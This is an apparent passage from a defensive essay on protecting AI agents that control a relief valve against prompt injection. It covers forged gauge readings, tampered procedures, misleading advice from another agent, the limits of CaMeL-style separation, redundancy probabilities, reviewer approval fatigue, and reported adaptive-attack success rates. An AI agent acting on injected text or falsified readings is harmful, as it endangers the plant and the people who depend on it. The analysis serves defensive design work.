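| A revised procedure lowers the limit to 15 MPa | The signature check stops a page that the engineering office didn't sign | A page signed by mistake passes, but the valve's own software keeps the old limit and blocks the action |
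| A gauge reads 16.8 MPa | A signature stops readings forged on the way from the gauge | A tampered gauge passes, but a second gauge on a separate path reads 15.5 MPa |
| Another agent reports high pressure and advises opening the valve | The advice takes the lowest label among its sources, so a stranger's claim can't authorise the action | Advice based on a tampered gauge with a trusted label passes, but the second gauge contradicts it |

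Separating control from data would stop only some of these attacks. If the manager's messages arrive in the user's turn, both CaMeL and FIDES treat them as trusted, so a thief with the manager's password can ask the agent to open the valve. CaMeL would stop the revised procedure from changing an existing plan, but it would also stop a genuine revision from doing so. A false reading could trigger a branch that the planner wrote for a real emergency. Multi-CaMeL would pass along the other agent's advice as data, which could also trigger such a branch.

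The pressure reading is the last defence in most of these cases. An adversary who can falsify it is much more likely to succeed through the other channels too, so the second gauge is very important.

### What a second source is worth

Let $A$ be the event that the adversary can falsify the first gauge, and $B$ the event that they can falsify the second. If the team opens the valve only when both gauges show high pressure, the adversary needs both:

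$$P(A \cap B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose the adversary can falsify the first gauge with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.05. If the two are independent, $P(B \mid A)$ is also 0.05, and the adversary can falsify both with probability $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. This makes a false opening 20 times less likely than with the first gauge alone.

If both gauges instead share a data collector that the adversary has a 0.1 chance of controlling, then $P(B \mid A) = 1$ and the chance that both are falsified is 0.1, so the second gauge adds no protection. If half of the ways to falsify the first gauge also give access to the second, the chance is about 0.05.

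If a false opening costs $H$, the second gauge saves on average

$$\big(P(A) - P(A \cap B)\big) \times H$$

per attempted attack. That is $0.095H$ with separate paths and zero with a fully shared one. A deployer will rarely know these probabilities with any precision, but can usually find out what the two gauges share.

Requiring agreement also gives the adversary a new option. If the pressure really is too high, they can keep the valve closed by making either gauge read normal. With independent gauges, the chance that they can do this is $0.1 + 0.05 - 0.005 = 0.145$, compared with 0.1 when the team relied on the first gauge alone. A third independent gauge, which the adversary can also falsify with probability 0.05, allows a better rule:

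| Rule for opening the valve | Adversary can cause a false opening | Adversary can block a needed opening |
|---|---|---|
| First gauge shows high pressure | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two gauges do | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Any two of three gauges do | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. If a separate mechanical valve opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure, blocking the team's valve does less harm, and requiring both gauges may be the better choice.

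### False alarms, delay and approval fatigue

Accidental faults have a similar effect. If each gauge independently misses a real pressure rise 1% of the time, a rule that requires both gauges to show the rise will miss it about 2% of the time. Text filters also raise false alarms. On AgentDyn, two that scan for planted commands also blocked helpful instructions, and the agents' usefulness fell almost to zero.

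The acceptable delay depends on the action. The log proxy's median delay of 14 seconds per call may be fine for reviewing yesterday's alerts but too slow for a relief valve. It makes sense to use slow checks where waiting is safe and to prepare fast ones, such as fixed limits on instrument readings, for emergencies.

Many designs leave a decision to a person when the software can't make it. Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers' warning about user fatigue, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Suppose a team asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The reviewer will see a malicious request about once every 50 days. After approving thousands of harmless ones, they probably won't still be reading each request carefully.

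Asking people for approval less often should help. Microsoft's labels let the software ask only in certain cases, such as when an action would reveal information to someone who doesn't already have access to it. The request can also show where the untrusted data came from, which is more useful to a reviewer than the agent's own explanation. However, a reviewer still can't verify a gauge reading by looking at a screen that displays the same reading.

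### How far to rely on model training

Training reduces the authority a model gives to outside text, and it has some advantages over external software. Nobody has to label every field or write a policy for every tool, and the agent can work without a fixed plan and respond to what it finds. Training can also help against attacks whose only result is text, such as a misleading summary, which CaMeL does not aim to prevent. GPT-5.5's clean record without CaMeL suggests that training alone may now be enough against familiar attacks.

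Defences that stop familiar attacks can still fail when attackers adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of 12 published defences that rely on training, prompting or text filters. Most were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Progent's small test doesn't show that outside software would do better against equally capable attackers, but persuasive text can't make a fixed rule allow an action it blocks.

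Developers also combine training with filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, an adaptive attacker working through a browser succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is too strict for an agent that summarises public web pages, where mistakes are usually easy to correct and a strict outside defence might prevent much of the work. It is about right for an agent that controls a relief valve, where the adversary may need to succeed only once. The plant would need the second gauge anyway, because training the agent to resist commands doesn't expose a false reading.
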